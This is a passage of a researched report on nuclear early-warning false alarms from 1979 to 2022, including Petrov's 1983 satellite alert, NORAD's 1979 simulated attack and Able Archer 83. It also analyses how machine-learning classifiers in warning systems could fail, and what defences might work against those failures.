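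Petrov also said a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks before the system reported it. If each check had stopped half of all false signals, independently of the others, a false signal would have passed 28 checks about once in 268 million tries. Five passed within minutes, so the checks can't have been independent, presumably because they all examined the same light from the same satellite.

### Why Petrov doubted the computer

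Petrov was unusually well placed to distrust the program. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) describes him as deputy head of the department of combat algorithms, who spent most of his time fine-tuning Oko's software and also worked shifts in the command centre. He knew the system had gone into service with flaws. Although his crew checked the equipment and software that night and found no malfunction, he decided less than five minutes after the alert began that it was false.

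Some of his reasons were much better than others. The best was probably that operators looking directly at the satellite's pictures saw no missiles. The pictures weren't fully independent evidence, because they came from the same satellite as the alarm, but they had not gone through the program that raised it.

Petrov's best-known reason for doubting the alarm was the small number of missiles. As he explained in The Washington Post's *'I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut'* (1999), nobody would begin a war with just five. His training had told him to expect a massive American first strike, so a deliberate attack with only five missiles was unlikely. This reasoning could not rule out a small or accidental launch, and it depended on how many clouds happened to reflect the light. He also thought that a surprise attack was improbable even in a tense year, which amounts to using the base rate.

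Petrov had a further reason to doubt the alarm, which was that ground radars showed no missiles either. But those radars couldn't detect missiles below the horizon. Forden and colleagues estimate that Soviet radars gave up to 15 minutes' warning and satellites perhaps 30, so the radars would have shown nothing in the first five minutes whether or not there was an attack.

The oddest reason he gave, in an interview with the BBC, was that the alert was too strong and clear. He doubted that a real target could have passed every check so easily. In the same interview, he put the odds at 50–50 and said he had never been certain.

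The accounts disagree on several points:

| Point | One account | Another account |
|---|---|---|
| Working satellites | Nine (Forden and colleagues) | Seven (Podvig) |
| Height of the satellite near the top of its orbit | Almost 32,000 km (Forden and colleagues) | About 39,700 km for this type of orbit (Podvig) |
| How the alarm went up the chain | Petrov chose not to report an attack (BBC) | The system had already sent it up automatically (The Washington Post, Podvig) |
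| Likely response to a confirmed alarm | Nuclear retaliation (BBC) | At most a preliminary command, then waiting for explosions (Podvig) |
| What happened to Petrov | A reprimand for mistakes in the logbook (BBC) | Neither punishment nor reward (The Washington Post) |

Seven satellites looks right, because the launch dates and lifetimes in Podvig's 2002 history also give seven on that date.

The disagreement about how the Soviet Union would have responded matters much more. In the popular version, Petrov alone prevented a nuclear war. Podvig argues that the Soviet Union planned to absorb an attack and then retaliate. On receiving an alarm, its leaders could have issued a preliminary command, which would have made it technically possible to send a launch order but would not have launched any missiles. They would then have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig also thinks that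 the higher command posts would probably have recognised the alarm as false without Petrov, and calls the danger "somewhat exaggerated". Forden, by contrast, suggests that the Soviet Union might have launched by mistake if the glint had produced reports of hundreds of missiles.

Podvig's account is more convincing because it sets out the steps between an alarm and a launch. But it rests mostly on memoirs and interviews, since almost no documents on Soviet nuclear incidents are available. It also describes Soviet procedure, which may differ from today's. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has allowed a nuclear response to reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way. Podvig suspects this is partly meant to keep an attacker uncertain.

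### The repair

The Washington Post reported that engineers rewrote the program that was supposed to filter out such reflections. The Soviet Union also began watching the missile fields from a second angle, using a satellite in a fixed position over the eastern Atlantic. A cloud that reflects sunlight towards one satellite usually won't reflect it towards a distant one, so at least one of the two views should be free of glint.

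The second angle may have been only partly a response to the false alarm, although Forden and colleagues treat it as one. Podvig's launch list dates the first operational satellite of this kind to March 1984, six months after the alarm, but shows an earlier satellite going to the same type of orbit in 1975. Whatever the motive, a second angle is a more general remedy than a new filter because it helps against any reflection that depends on direction, including kinds that nobody has thought of.

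### The radar alarm of 3 October 1979

An American radar, also using older automation, had produced a similar error four years earlier, which led the Pentagon to phone William Odom at four in the morning. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, a memo written that day, Odom (1979) records that one of three radars on the West Coast had reported a submarine-launched missile "with high confidence". The predicted impact point was in the sea, 150 nautical miles off Oregon.

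An attack on empty ocean makes little sense, but a program that only classifies tracks cannot take that into account. The duty officer in the Pentagon considered a higher-level conference with the national security adviser and the defence secretary. He held off because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

Hart and Goldwater attribute the alarm to a rocket body in low orbit that was close to falling back to Earth. Such an object is easy to confuse with a missile because a radar follows only a short piece of its path, and software then works out where it came from and where it will land. For a spent rocket stage on its way down, both results can be plausible for a missile.

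It is not certain that a falling Soviet object caused the alarm. Two days after it, Odom (1979), in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, reported that further investigation had made this explanation look "less probable". There was no sign of a malfunction, and the software was supposed to tell falling objects from missiles. Odom thought the cause might never be known. Hart and Goldwater wrote a year later, after official briefings, so they may have had better information, but they give the explanation in a single line without evidence.

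A few weeks before, however, another radar had reported a track with "high confidence" that did come from a real object, which was falling from space. Odom also recalled hearing NORAD repeat over the phone that it had "high confidence in the system". On a plain reading, that means the equipment was working properly, but somebody who believes that a missile will land in four minutes could easily take it to mean that NORAD was confident the missile was real.

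### How a learned program acquires a lean

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, note that programs built from if-then rules are often reliable in predictable settings and poor in novel ones. The 1983 alarm fits that description well. A program that learns from examples does not need an engineer to foresee every case, but it can become biased in several other ways. There is no public record of such a program causing a nuclear alarm, so what follows is mostly argument from how machine learning works, with some evidence from civilian systems.

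Developers have to simulate the attacks that a program learns from, because nobody has recordings of a real one. If all the "attack" examples come from a simulator and all the "no attack" examples come from real sensors, the two sets will also differ in ways unrelated to the missiles. The simulated data may have smoother noise, for example. Training rewards the program for using any difference that separates the two sets, so it may partly learn to detect simulations. It would do very well in tests that used the same mixture of data. In service, it might miss a real attack, yet report one with near certainty if somebody fed simulated data into the live system. Simulated data entered NORAD's live system in this way in November 1979.

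A simulator also reflects its designers' assumptions about what an attack looks like. If every simulated attack involves hundreds of missiles, a program trained on them will learn to treat a warning of five missiles as a false alarm, as Petrov correctly did in 1983. But it would also be prone to classify a small real attack as false and a false warning of a large attack as real.

A model can work well on data like its training data and badly on other data, a problem called distribution shift. Rautenbach describes two examples from a 2019 article in *Nature*. Graduate students in California trained a program that consistently beat Atari video games, but it failed when they added one or two random pixels to the screen. In the other example, some of the best image classifiers of the time misidentified objects that had been rotated. These examples are evidence that the problem exists, but not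 of how often a warning program would fail, because today's models are much stronger and neither experiment used infrared or radar data.

A warning program will meet new conditions. The planned low-orbit satellites will observe the Earth from a different height and angle than the satellites that produced most existing recordings. Other countries will build missiles with different motors, and fires will break out in new places.

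A shift towards missed launches can go on for a long time because it is harder to notice than a shift towards false alarms. If Northrop Grumman's false-track filter performed as well in service as in its trial, operators would be left with about 1,300 false tracks a month. If a change of satellite cut the removal rate to 60%, they would have about 2,600 and would notice quickly. If the same change made the filter discard 5% of real launches, it would lose about one every four months, and operators might never find out because they don't see what the filter discards.

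Engineers can look for this before deployment by testing the program on conditions left out of its training data. They could train it on data from every satellite but one and test it on the remaining satellite, or hold out a whole autumn. A test on tracks chosen at random from the same archive is much easier to pass, because one large fire may produce hundreds of similar tracks, some of which will end up in the training set and others in the test set.

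Engineers can usually establish later whether a track was a missile, but there is no similar way to establish whether unusual activity was preparation for an attack that never came. The label for that activity in the training data therefore has to be an analyst's opinion. Rautenbach worries that a program trained on such labels could give too much weight to an adversary's standard activity and warn of an attack.

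The Soviet Union of 1983 shows how bad such labels could be. According to a former CIA analyst and a CIA study cited by The Washington Post, the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, was obsessed with the possibility of a surprise attack and told spies around the world to look for signs of one. A model trained on their reports would have learned to treat whatever they reported as a sign of preparations for war. Rautenbach counts AI's lack of fear among its advantages in a crisis, but this model would still have reproduced the effects of other people's fear.

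Developers can weight missed missiles more heavily than false alarms when they train the program. If a miss counts 20 times as much, the program will in effect multiply the odds of a missile by 20. A track with a true 5% chance of being a missile then gets a score of about 51%.

A bias towards reporting an attack can be sensible in a system whose job is to avoid missing launches. It becomes a problem when people further along the chain don't know about it and add caution of their own. Suppose three programs in a row each multiply the odds that a track is a missile by five, and each uses the previous program's score without correcting for this. A track with a 1% chance of being a missile would end up with a score of about 56%, even though none of the three teams had done anything unreasonable.

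**Confidence on unfamiliar inputs.** Suppose a program separates missiles from clouds by brightness alone. Its training data contains equal numbers of each. Clouds have an average brightness of 2 and missiles 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. A reading of 3 is equally likely to be either. Above that, each extra unit of brightness multiplies the odds of a missile by about 7.4, so the program gives a reading of 4 an 88% chance of being a missile.

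Now a cloud reflects sunlight like a mirror and gives a reading of 10. The program calculates odds of about 1.2 million to one that it is a missile. But only about one missile in a billion should be that bright, so the sensible conclusion is that something strange is going on. The program can't reach that conclusion because it can only choose between "cloud" and "missile", and "missile" fits better. Modern classifiers are far more complicated, but they can fail in a similar way. Horowitz and colleagues cite a 2015 experiment in which image-recognition networks made high-confidence predictions about unrecognisable images. Researchers had made those images on purpose, and deliberately misleading inputs are a separate danger from sunlight on clouds.

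### The same night with a learned model

A learned model in Petrov's bunker could have made much the same mistake. The system had been on full duty for less than a year, so its archive might well have contained no example of that alignment of sun, cloud and satellite. The model could still have given the glint a very high score. If it treated each bright cloud as separate evidence, it would again have reported five reflections as a missile strike. The alarm would also still have gone automatically to the General Staff, because its transmission did not depend on how the program made its classifications.

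However, a model that also used motion might have detected that the bright spots did not climb like missiles. How much this would have helped depends on how long it waited before reporting.

A learned model would have been harder to repair. In 1983 engineers could find the part of the program that dealt with reflections and rewrite it. With a learned model, they would have to collect or simulate examples of the glint, retrain the model and check that it hadn't become worse at something else. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) notes that people normally don't know how an AI system reaches its conclusions, so they can't be certain its assessment is correct. Petrov knew how his software worked, whereas an officer doing the same job with a learned model might know the training data and test results but would find it much harder to explain why the model had accepted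 five particular tracks.

### Where learned models do better

Learned models nevertheless have an advantage over hand-written rules in rejecting sunlight, fires and debris. A fire stays in one place, a missile climbs and accelerates until its motor burns out, and a reflection changes as the satellite moves. An engineer can write a rule for each of these, but very hardly for every mixture of brightness, speed, duration and altitude. A learned model can weigh all of these together, and American satellites supply thousands of harmless events a month for it to learn from. Russia's warning system had also built up an "enviable database of natural phenomena" over more than 15 years by 2000, according to Forden and colleagues.

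In its trial, Northrop's filter removed false tracks that the existing processing software had let through, which is direct evidence for this advantage. The evidence is much weaker for rare nuisances than for common ones such as fires, because a trial can include very few examples of events that happen once in several years.

Fixed rules handle some rare cases better than a learned model does. The positions of the sun and the satellites are known years ahead, so an engineer can write a rule, without any examples of glint, that requires a second viewing angle whenever the sun is nearly in line with a missile field. Software can also compare a radar track with a catalogue of objects already in orbit before classifying it as a missile. The sensible design is probably to combine a learned model for everyday clutter with fixed physical checks.

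In 2019 Horowitz and colleagues thought cautious government bureaucracies were unlikely to be among the first to use machine learning for nuclear operations. The American filter and the Pentagon's 2026 request for AI throughout the warning chain suggest interest in using AI for warning, at least, has grown faster than they expected.

### Defences against unfamiliar inputs

The simplest defence is to measure how far a new input is from anything in the training data and warn the operator if it is too far. In the brightness example, a program could flag any reading more than three standard deviations from both averages. This rule would catch the glint at 10 and flag only about one ordinary missile in 740. But a weaker glint with a reading of 5 would look like a normal missile, score 98% and go unflagged. Image-recognition researchers have the same problem. Their detectors are good at spotting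 inputs that look nothing like the training data but considerably worse at spotting those that closely resemble it.

A new type of missile would also look unfamiliar. If the software discarded everything unfamiliar, it would remove glints but miss an enemy's newest weapons. It should therefore flag unfamiliar signals for closer examination and never dismiss them.

Another defence is to train several models and check whether they agree. This helps only if their errors are independent. Three models trained on the same archive, with no examples of mirror-like clouds, will probably all misclassify them. The models need different data, such as brightness for one, motion for another and a different satellite's view for the third. This applies dual phenomenology to training as well as to sensors.

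The program can also abstain, answering "can't tell" when the evidence is strange or the models disagree. If a filter abstained on 5% of 6,500 events a month, operators would have to examine about 11 a day, which seems manageable for a staffed command centre. But the average is misleading here as well, because abstentions would cluster on the strangest days, and a severe crisis might well be one of them.

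An officer who gets "can't tell" from the AI during a crisis still has to decide how to respond. Having the AI abstain achieves very little if the rules treat uncertainty as a possible sign of attack. It works best when the officer has time to wait for data from another satellite or from the radars. Rautenbach's main proposals therefore concern policy more than software. They are to move away from launch on warning or to take silo-based missiles off high alert, so that leaders have longer to question the AI's output.

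## Exercises and test launches mistaken for attack

A warning system can measure everything correctly and still report an attack that isn't happening. Military exercises include much of what armed forces would do in a war, such as moving troops, changing radio procedures, sending staff to bunkers and firing missiles. A satellite can correctly detect a missile launched for training, but a person or program can then misjudge the purpose of the launch. More accurate sensors do little to prevent that mistake.

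Warning staff can't ignore exercises, because states have used them as cover. The Soviet Union did so in 1968 to move troops into Czechoslovakia. In February 2022, Russian troops who had gone to Belarus for an announced exercise took part in the invasion of Ukraine.

### Warning before a launch

Tactical warning comes from detecting an attack that has already begun, such as a missile in flight. Strategic warning comes earlier and can give leaders days instead of minutes. Analysts infer it from troop movements, communications and other signs of preparation, but they can't measure an adversary's intentions the way radar measures a missile's course and speed. Leaders also learn within about half an hour whether a tactical alarm was false, because the missile either lands or doesn't. If analysts issue a strategic warning and no attack comes, they may never know whether they were wrong or the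 other side changed its mind.

### What RYAN watched for

The Soviet programme RYAN, named after the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack", was an attempt to make strategic warning systematic. In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, told a KGB conference that the new American government was actively preparing for war. In February 1983 KGB headquarters ordered its offices in NATO countries to look for preparations for a nuclear attack. The offices had to report every two weeks, even if they had found nothing new.

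The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) shows how wide the search became. Officers were to look for unusual numbers of cars parked at the White House, former presidents arriving in Washington and officials suddenly leaving dinners. *The War Scare That Wasn't* (Miles, 2020) reports that they were also to watch for major blood drives, the mass slaughter of livestock and museums closing to move their collections. By 1986 the list had reached 292 indicators. *Forecasting Nuclear War* (Schaefer, Jones and Fischer) reports that East German intelligence thought it could at least partly cover 226 of them.

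Some of these signs are more sensible than they sound. In January 2022 American officials took the arrival of blood supplies near Ukraine's border as evidence that Russia might invade. But with such a long list, at least one sign will nearly always appear. If each of the 292 signs had a 1% chance of appearing in a quiet fortnight, independently of the others, at least one would appear in about 95% of quiet fortnights.

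A large exercise produces many signs of attack together, so requiring ten signs at once before raising an alarm would not reliably prevent false alarms. Ten or more would coincide by chance only about once in 50 years, but if NATO's autumn exercises produced ten of them, the alarm would go off every year.

The KGB's catalogue also counted opposite events as warnings of attack. It listed both large exercises by American strategic forces and an end to scheduled exercises and test launches, and both rushed and halted maintenance at missile silos. Each entry is plausible on its own, because a country about to attack might do any of these things. An event's value as a warning depends on how much more often it happens before an attack than in an ordinary month, and nobody had records of nuclear attacks from which to work that out. The compilers saw part of the problem, because one entry counts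 unusual activity by NATO staffs only when it isn't part of a large staff exercise.

### A score for the balance of power

The KGB also had a computer model, but it mainly measured the balance of power rather than signs of an imminent attack. The fullest American account is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that the US government declassified in 2015 with many deletions. The model went into use in 1979 and contained 40,000 weighted elements, which reportedly reflected the factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 KGB employees fed it new data.

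The model set the combined economic, military and political power of the United States at 100 and scored the Soviet Union against it. Its makers thought the Soviet Union would be safe at 60 and have a comfortable margin at 70. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

According to a passage whose source is blacked out, the Soviet Union would then attack first within a few weeks. However, the advisory board found no sign that the model was linked to military plans, or that the Politburo, the Soviet Union's top political body, had made contingency plans based on it.

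Even an accurate score of 45 would have shown only that the United States was stronger, not that it meant to attack. The analysts assumed that the Americans might strike if they ever gained a decisive lead. Yet the United States had held a much greater nuclear advantage in the late 1940s, when it alone had the bomb, and had not attacked the Soviet Union. A precise number may have made the assumption harder to see. Almost all the top Soviet leaders had trained as engineers, and the board suspected that a scientific-looking model would have appealed to them.

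### How demand for reports produced alarm

The KGB's political officers in London did not believe an American surprise attack was imminent, but they supplied evidence of one because headquarters wanted it. In March 1984 the London office took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and sent it to Moscow as a top-priority cable marked "of strategic importance". A junior officer sent another urgent message after listening to a BBC report. The office also passed on a story about a local campaign for blood donors, which Moscow praised as especially interesting.

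The KGB's custom of leaving specific sources out of its reports made this worse. An analyst in Moscow couldn't easily tell whether three alarming reports came from three agents or from one newspaper. The reporting was also one-sided, because officers were looking for signs of war and not for evidence that life in London was normal. The advisory board described a cycle in which worried leaders prompted more reports, which worried them further.

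All three examples date from after the exercise that made RYAN famous, so they can't explain what happened during it. There is some earlier evidence of the same habit. In 1983 two officers complained to the head of the London office that Moscow was wrong about American plans, and they thought their own office's alarmist reports might be partly to blame.

In August 1984 Lev Shapkin, a senior KGB official, discussed the danger of misleading indicators with Markus Wolf, East Germany's foreign intelligence chief. Wolf wrote afterwards that analysts would have to keep checking whether developments "actually constitute a crisis or not", according to Schaefer and colleagues.

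### Able Archer 83

From 7 to 11 November 1983, NATO held Able Archer, an annual exercise in which headquarters practised releasing nuclear weapons. It came six weeks after the Soviet satellite false alarm and just before new American missiles were due in West Germany. In the script, a conventional war in Europe had already begun, the Warsaw Pact had used chemical weapons, and NATO moved on to nuclear strikes. The 1983 exercise used a new procedure for sending release orders and simulated moving NATO's forces from normal readiness through several stages of alert. Some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

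The Soviet military reacted unusually strongly. It made more than 36 intelligence flights, and from 4 to 10 November it suspended nearly all other flights, probably to keep aircraft available for combat. Helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would deliver them. Soviet air forces in East Germany and Poland went on heightened alert.

The advisory board had little doubt that the exercise genuinely worried the Soviet Union, but found the depth of that worry "difficult to gauge". It thought at least some Soviet forces were preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike hidden behind the exercise, but acknowledged that American intelligence had detected no large-scale preparations for war. Others have been less cautious. The National Security Archive, whose researchers pressed for the review's release, presents the review as proof that the war scare was real. After the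 State Department published more documents in 2021, Kaplan (2021) wrote in *Apocalypse Averted* that the two countries had come closer to nuclear war than historians had known.

Miles argues from the archives of former Warsaw Pact countries that there was no near miss. The archives show that East German and Czechoslovak intelligence understood the exercise well. An East German briefing written beforehand said that the nuclear scenario served the purposes of the exercise and did not reflect NATO's view of the international situation. An East German spy inside NATO headquarters also reported no preparations for war.

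The Politburo's next meeting, on 15 November, dealt only with domestic matters. Mikhail Gorbachev, then a member, later said that the exercise had never come to the Politburo's attention. Much of the case for a near miss comes from one source, Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who secretly worked for Britain. He remembered an urgent telegram about an alert at American bases, but nobody has found it.

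Miles also argues that RYAN could not have raised the alarm because it was still a research project in 1983. The KGB had not settled the list of indicators. A month before the exercise, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told the East Germans that the central decisions about the system had not yet been made. This seems to conflict with the American account of a model in use since 1979. Most likely, the American account describes an existing model of the balance of power, while Miles describes an unfinished system for weighing signs of attack.

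Miles says the Soviet alert ended on 9 November, exactly when the exercise script reached nuclear use. Commanders who feared that the exercise disguised an attack would hardly have relaxed then. The American review reports that the alert ended by 11 November, which would make this argument much weaker.

Miles is more convincing on the Soviet leadership, because the American reviewers had very little evidence from inside the Kremlin. But the main KGB and Russian military files remain closed, and the retired officials who denied any scare had reasons to play it down. Some Soviet commanders probably took precautions against a disguised attack, but there seems to be no good evidence that leaders considered striking first.

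The important American decision was not to respond in kind. Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of US Air Forces in Europe, saw signs of the Soviet alert and advised against raising American readiness to match it. Raising it would have given Soviet intelligence real preparations to report. The board thought the officers had acted correctly, but on instinct, because nobody had warned them what the Soviet moves might mean. It wanted analysts to estimate both how likely each explanation was and how dangerous it would be to reject it wrongly. In 1984 an analyst could reasonably have thought the Soviet fear was probably propaganda and still have advised against provoking the Soviets in case it was real.

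### AI that forecasts attack

Machine learning has revived the idea behind RYAN. In July 2021 General Glen VanHerck, then the commander of NORAD, said experiments had shown that AI could give days of warning by spotting changes in satellite and other data, such as a submarine getting ready to leave port. The software would then prompt an analyst to take a closer look.

Such software has advantages over RYAN. It can count vehicles in satellite images without pressure to please a superior, and it can learn from years of images what activity is normal in November, including exercises. It can also link each alert to the original image or report. That link is essential if the software uses news and social media, because a thousand posts may repeat one rumour.

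An AI warning system has no more examples of nuclear attack to learn from than the KGB had. At best it can learn to recognize unusual activity, and a new kind of exercise is unusual by definition. Able Archer 83 would probably have stood out from earlier exercises because NATO had changed its procedures.

Software could also repeat the cycle of demand and alarm without any frightened officers. If an alert makes the software direct more satellites at a base, the extra images will reveal more activity, and its warning score will rise unless it corrects for the extra images. Two countries' systems could also trigger each other's alarms if one side raises its readiness in response to a score and the other side's software counts that as a sign of attack. There is no documented case of AI doing this in a nuclear crisis.

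SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warned in 2025 that opaque recommendations from advisory software could bias military commanders towards acting. It also warned that a state convinced an attack was imminent might see striking first as its best option. This risk is especially relevant to strategic warning because it arrives before anyone has fired, when a state can still strike first.

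### Three launches without hostile intent

In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four submarine missiles near the Kuril Islands for training, which led to an American threat assessment conference. One missile had what Hart and Goldwater called an unusual "threat fan", or area where it might land. The fan is wide early in a flight, when a small error in speed or direction makes a large difference to the landing point, and narrows as more data arrive.

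In this case the fan reached as far as Oregon, about 6,000 km away. The missile was an SS-N-6, which could fly roughly 3,000 km at most. A program that recognised the missile type could therefore have ruled out Oregon, but not Alaska's Aleutian Islands.

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a four-stage research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. Norway had notified Russia weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the crews of the Russian radar that detected the rocket. It was larger than earlier research rockets launched from the island, and on radar it resembled a missile from an American submarine. Even a single missile could cause alarm, because Russian planners feared that an attacker might explode one warhead high overhead to blind their radars before the main attack. The next day President Boris Yeltsin said he had for the first time used his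 nuclear briefcase, the portable terminal for authorising a launch.

This was a serious false alarm, since it seems to have reached the president, but there is little to suggest that Russia came close to firing. Former CIA analyst Peter Pry treated it as the most dangerous moment of the nuclear age, which is hard to support. The rocket was flying north, away from Russia, and the radar could show this within minutes. Activating the briefcase lets leaders confer and does not launch anything. Most of the public evidence for how far the alarm went is Yeltsin's own remark, and he had an interest in showing that Russia's defences worked.

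On 9 March 2022, India accidentally fired a missile that flew about 124 km into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. The missile, widely identified as a BrahMos supersonic cruise missile, carried no warhead and killed nobody. India acknowledged the launch two days later and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. Its inquiry then found that officers had not followed procedure, and the government dismissed three of them.

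In this case the obvious conclusion from the track, that an Indian missile was flying into Pakistan, was correct, but no classifier could have determined from the track that the launch was accidental. Pakistan's best evidence of an accident was that there was only one missile and no crisis was under way. The same accident would have been much harder to recognise during the fighting between the two countries in May 2025.

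### The Hawaii alert of January 2018

In Hawaii the mistake began with a drill at the state's emergency management agency, and no sensor had detected anything. On the morning of 13 January 2018 a supervisor played the staff a recorded message made to sound as if it came from the US military's Pacific Command. Investigators from the Federal Communications Commission found that the recording included the words "exercise, exercise, exercise" but also, contrary to the script, "this is not a drill". One officer said he had heard only the second phrase. He selected the live alert from a menu and clicked yes at the confirmation prompt.

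Phones across Hawaii then showed a warning of an incoming ballistic missile. The confirmation box did not stop the alert because it was meant to catch accidental clicks, and the officer believed the attack was real. Officials learned within minutes that there was no missile, but they had no cancellation message prepared, and the correction took 38 minutes to reach people's phones. The alert went to the public and not to nuclear commanders, so it did not make a launch more likely. But it shows that every exercise message has to be labeled as an exercise in a form that software can check. Software that blocked live alerts in response to messages marked as drills would have prevented the false alarm.

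### Notices of launches and exercises

Governments can reduce these mistakes by telling each other in advance. The main agreements cover different things, and all of them leave gaps.

| Agreement | What it covers | Notice | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet, 1988 | Launches of intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | At least 24 hours | Separate from New START; Russia said in 2023 that it would keep to it |
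| US–Soviet, 1989 | One major strategic exercise a year that includes heavy bombers | At least 14 days | Separate from New START |
| Vienna Document, 2011 | Large troop exercises in Europe | At least 42 days | Russia has largely stopped applying it |
| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | Launches of ballistic missiles and space rockets | Before launch | Voluntary; more than 140 states, but not China or Pakistan |
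| India–Pakistan, 2005 | Flight tests of ballistic missiles | At least three days | Uncertain; in April 2025 Pakistan claimed a right to suspend all agreements with India |

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Its notifications and data exchanges had already stopped in 2023, when Russia suspended its participation and the United States withheld its data in response. The 1988 and 1989 notification agreements did not legally depend on New START, but that doesn't show that every notice still arrives.

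The 1988 agreement would cover a launch like the one from the Kurils. A staff exercise like Able Archer could still take place without formal notice, because it involves too few troops to require notice under the Vienna Document and does not involve bombers in a strategic exercise. The agreement between India and Pakistan does not cover cruise missiles, and no government can give advance notice of an accident.

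Launch notices could go straight into warning software. Each gives a date, a launch area and an expected impact area, which a program can compare with the track of a detected rocket or missile. The United States and Russia already exchange notices through dedicated centres. In 2000 they also agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow to share launch data, but it never opened. An automatic link from Russia's foreign ministry to its radar crews could have put Norway's notice of its 1995 launch on their screens.

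The software should label a track that matches an announced test rather than hide it, because an attacker could announce a test as cover. It should remove the label if the missile leaves the announced course or if more missiles appear than the notice listed.

Reliable notices would also make a missing one more alarming. If a country gives notice of 95% of its tests, a launch without notice is 20 times stronger evidence of an attack than if it never gave notice. At 99.9%, it is 1,000 times stronger. Warning staff would then need a quick way to ask the other side whether it had sent a notice that never reached them, as happened with Norway's.

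## Bad data from old files, simulations and other machines

The Russian radar crew that detected Norway's research rocket in 1995 had not received a notice that would have explained it. Warning staff can also receive information that is wrong. In this section, bad data means input that is already wrong when it reaches a correctly working program. Better software often can't fix this, because even a perfect missile classifier should report an attack when it receives a perfect simulation of one.

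Some bad data was true once, like the file on a military base that has since closed. Some was never meant to be taken as real, like the simulated attacks that engineers use in tests. And some is another machine's output, which somebody has mistaken for evidence. (An adversary may also falsify data on purpose, but that calls for different defences.)

In 1979, simulated data caused a false nuclear alarm in a system that did not use machine learning. In 2026, during the American war with Iran, old data contributed to a strike on a school, and a chatbot's mistake nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. The 2026 cases happened in a conventional war and did not involve a warning of attack, so they are only indirect evidence about early warning.

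### The simulated attack of 9 November 1979

In 1979 NORAD tested new software on the same computers it used for live missile warning. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) describes the system, called 427M, as 84 computers with more than ten million software instructions. NORAD officials knew that testing on the live system was a problem. They had asked for a separate test computer but didn't get the money, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

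On 9 November a simulated Soviet attack crossed from a test into the live warning display, which showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles. The system automatically sent the same data to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* points out that a local glitch seemed unlikely because the attack appeared at all four major American command posts. The four displays agreed only because they all showed the output of NORAD's computers.

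The most useful account of the next few minutes is a memo from Defence Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). NORAD's staff could not immediately tell that the attack was simulated, so they started the procedures for a mass missile raid. The duty officer in the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference.

Within a minute, officials at the Pentagon and Strategic Air Command noticed that something was wrong, because they also received data directly from the sensors. The infrared satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites had detected no launches to match the display and the radars had detected no submarine missiles. Less than six minutes after the first alarm, participants in the conference had firmly concluded that the attack was spurious, and nobody convened a missile attack conference.

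By then ten fighters had taken off. The flying command post from which a president would direct a nuclear war had also taken off, without the president or the defence secretary on board.

Accounts differ on how far the nuclear forces reacted. IPS's *Nuclear False Warnings & the Risk of Catastrophe* (2019) states that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, and the Union of Concerned Scientists says bomber crews went to their planes. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered a higher alert for any nuclear force. His version is probably closer to the truth. Although he had an obvious reason to reassure the president, he was writing within two weeks of the alarm and had access to the military's own reports.

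### The wrong tape and the 3 a.m. call

NORAD's commander was not sure whether human error, computer error or both had caused the false alarm, and he later acknowledged that the exact failure could not be reproduced. The National Security Archive calls the popular account, in which somebody at NORAD loaded a training tape into the wrong computer, a distortion. A State Department cable from the time mentions the mistaken transmission of part of a test tape, so there may well have been a tape, but it is doubtful that a careless operator was to blame.

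If an operator had picked up the wrong tape, better training might have been enough. But NORAD had a route by which test data could reach the live display, and the safest response was to remove it because nobody could fully explain how the data had passed through.

Robert Gates, a former member of the national security staff who later became defence secretary, described in his memoirs how the alarm reached Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. William Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report about 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to report 2,200. One minute before Brzezinski intended to ring the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no launches.

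This does not fit the declassified records well. Brown's memo mentions more than 200 missiles but no larger wave, and the notes that Odom and Brzezinski attached to it do not mention a call. Records do show early-morning alarms on other dates. Odom got a call at 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, and a White House memo places the conference of 3 June 1980 in the early morning. The National Security Archive accepted Brzezinski's story in 2012, but notes by Odom released in 2020 suggest that Brzezinski may have merged two alarms. The alarm of 9 November certainly happened, but it is much less certain that it ended with a minute to spare.

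### A separate place for tests

After the alarm, NORAD banned anyone from connecting the test computer to the main system without advance coordination and warning. It then spent $16 million on a separate test facility in Colorado Springs, with computers that worked like those in the command post. Engineers there could test new software under heavy load without touching the live system. GAO concluded that this type of false alert should not recur. The facility could not prevent other types, and seven months after the alarm, a faulty chip put false missile counts into NORAD's messages.

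Machine learning makes it more important to keep simulated and live data apart, because developers would need simulated attacks every time they retrained a program. They would also want the simulations to be as realistic as possible, which would make simulated data harder to recognise if it leaked into a live system.

In 1979 the simulation reached the display but not the direct feeds from the satellites and radars, so officials could quickly establish that the attack wasn't real. A good test of sensor fusion software would have to simulate consistent infrared and radar data. If that test data leaked into the live system before the point where the feeds divide, dual phenomenology, the check that two different types of sensor detect the same attack, would seem to confirm the simulated attack.

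### The strike on the school in Minab

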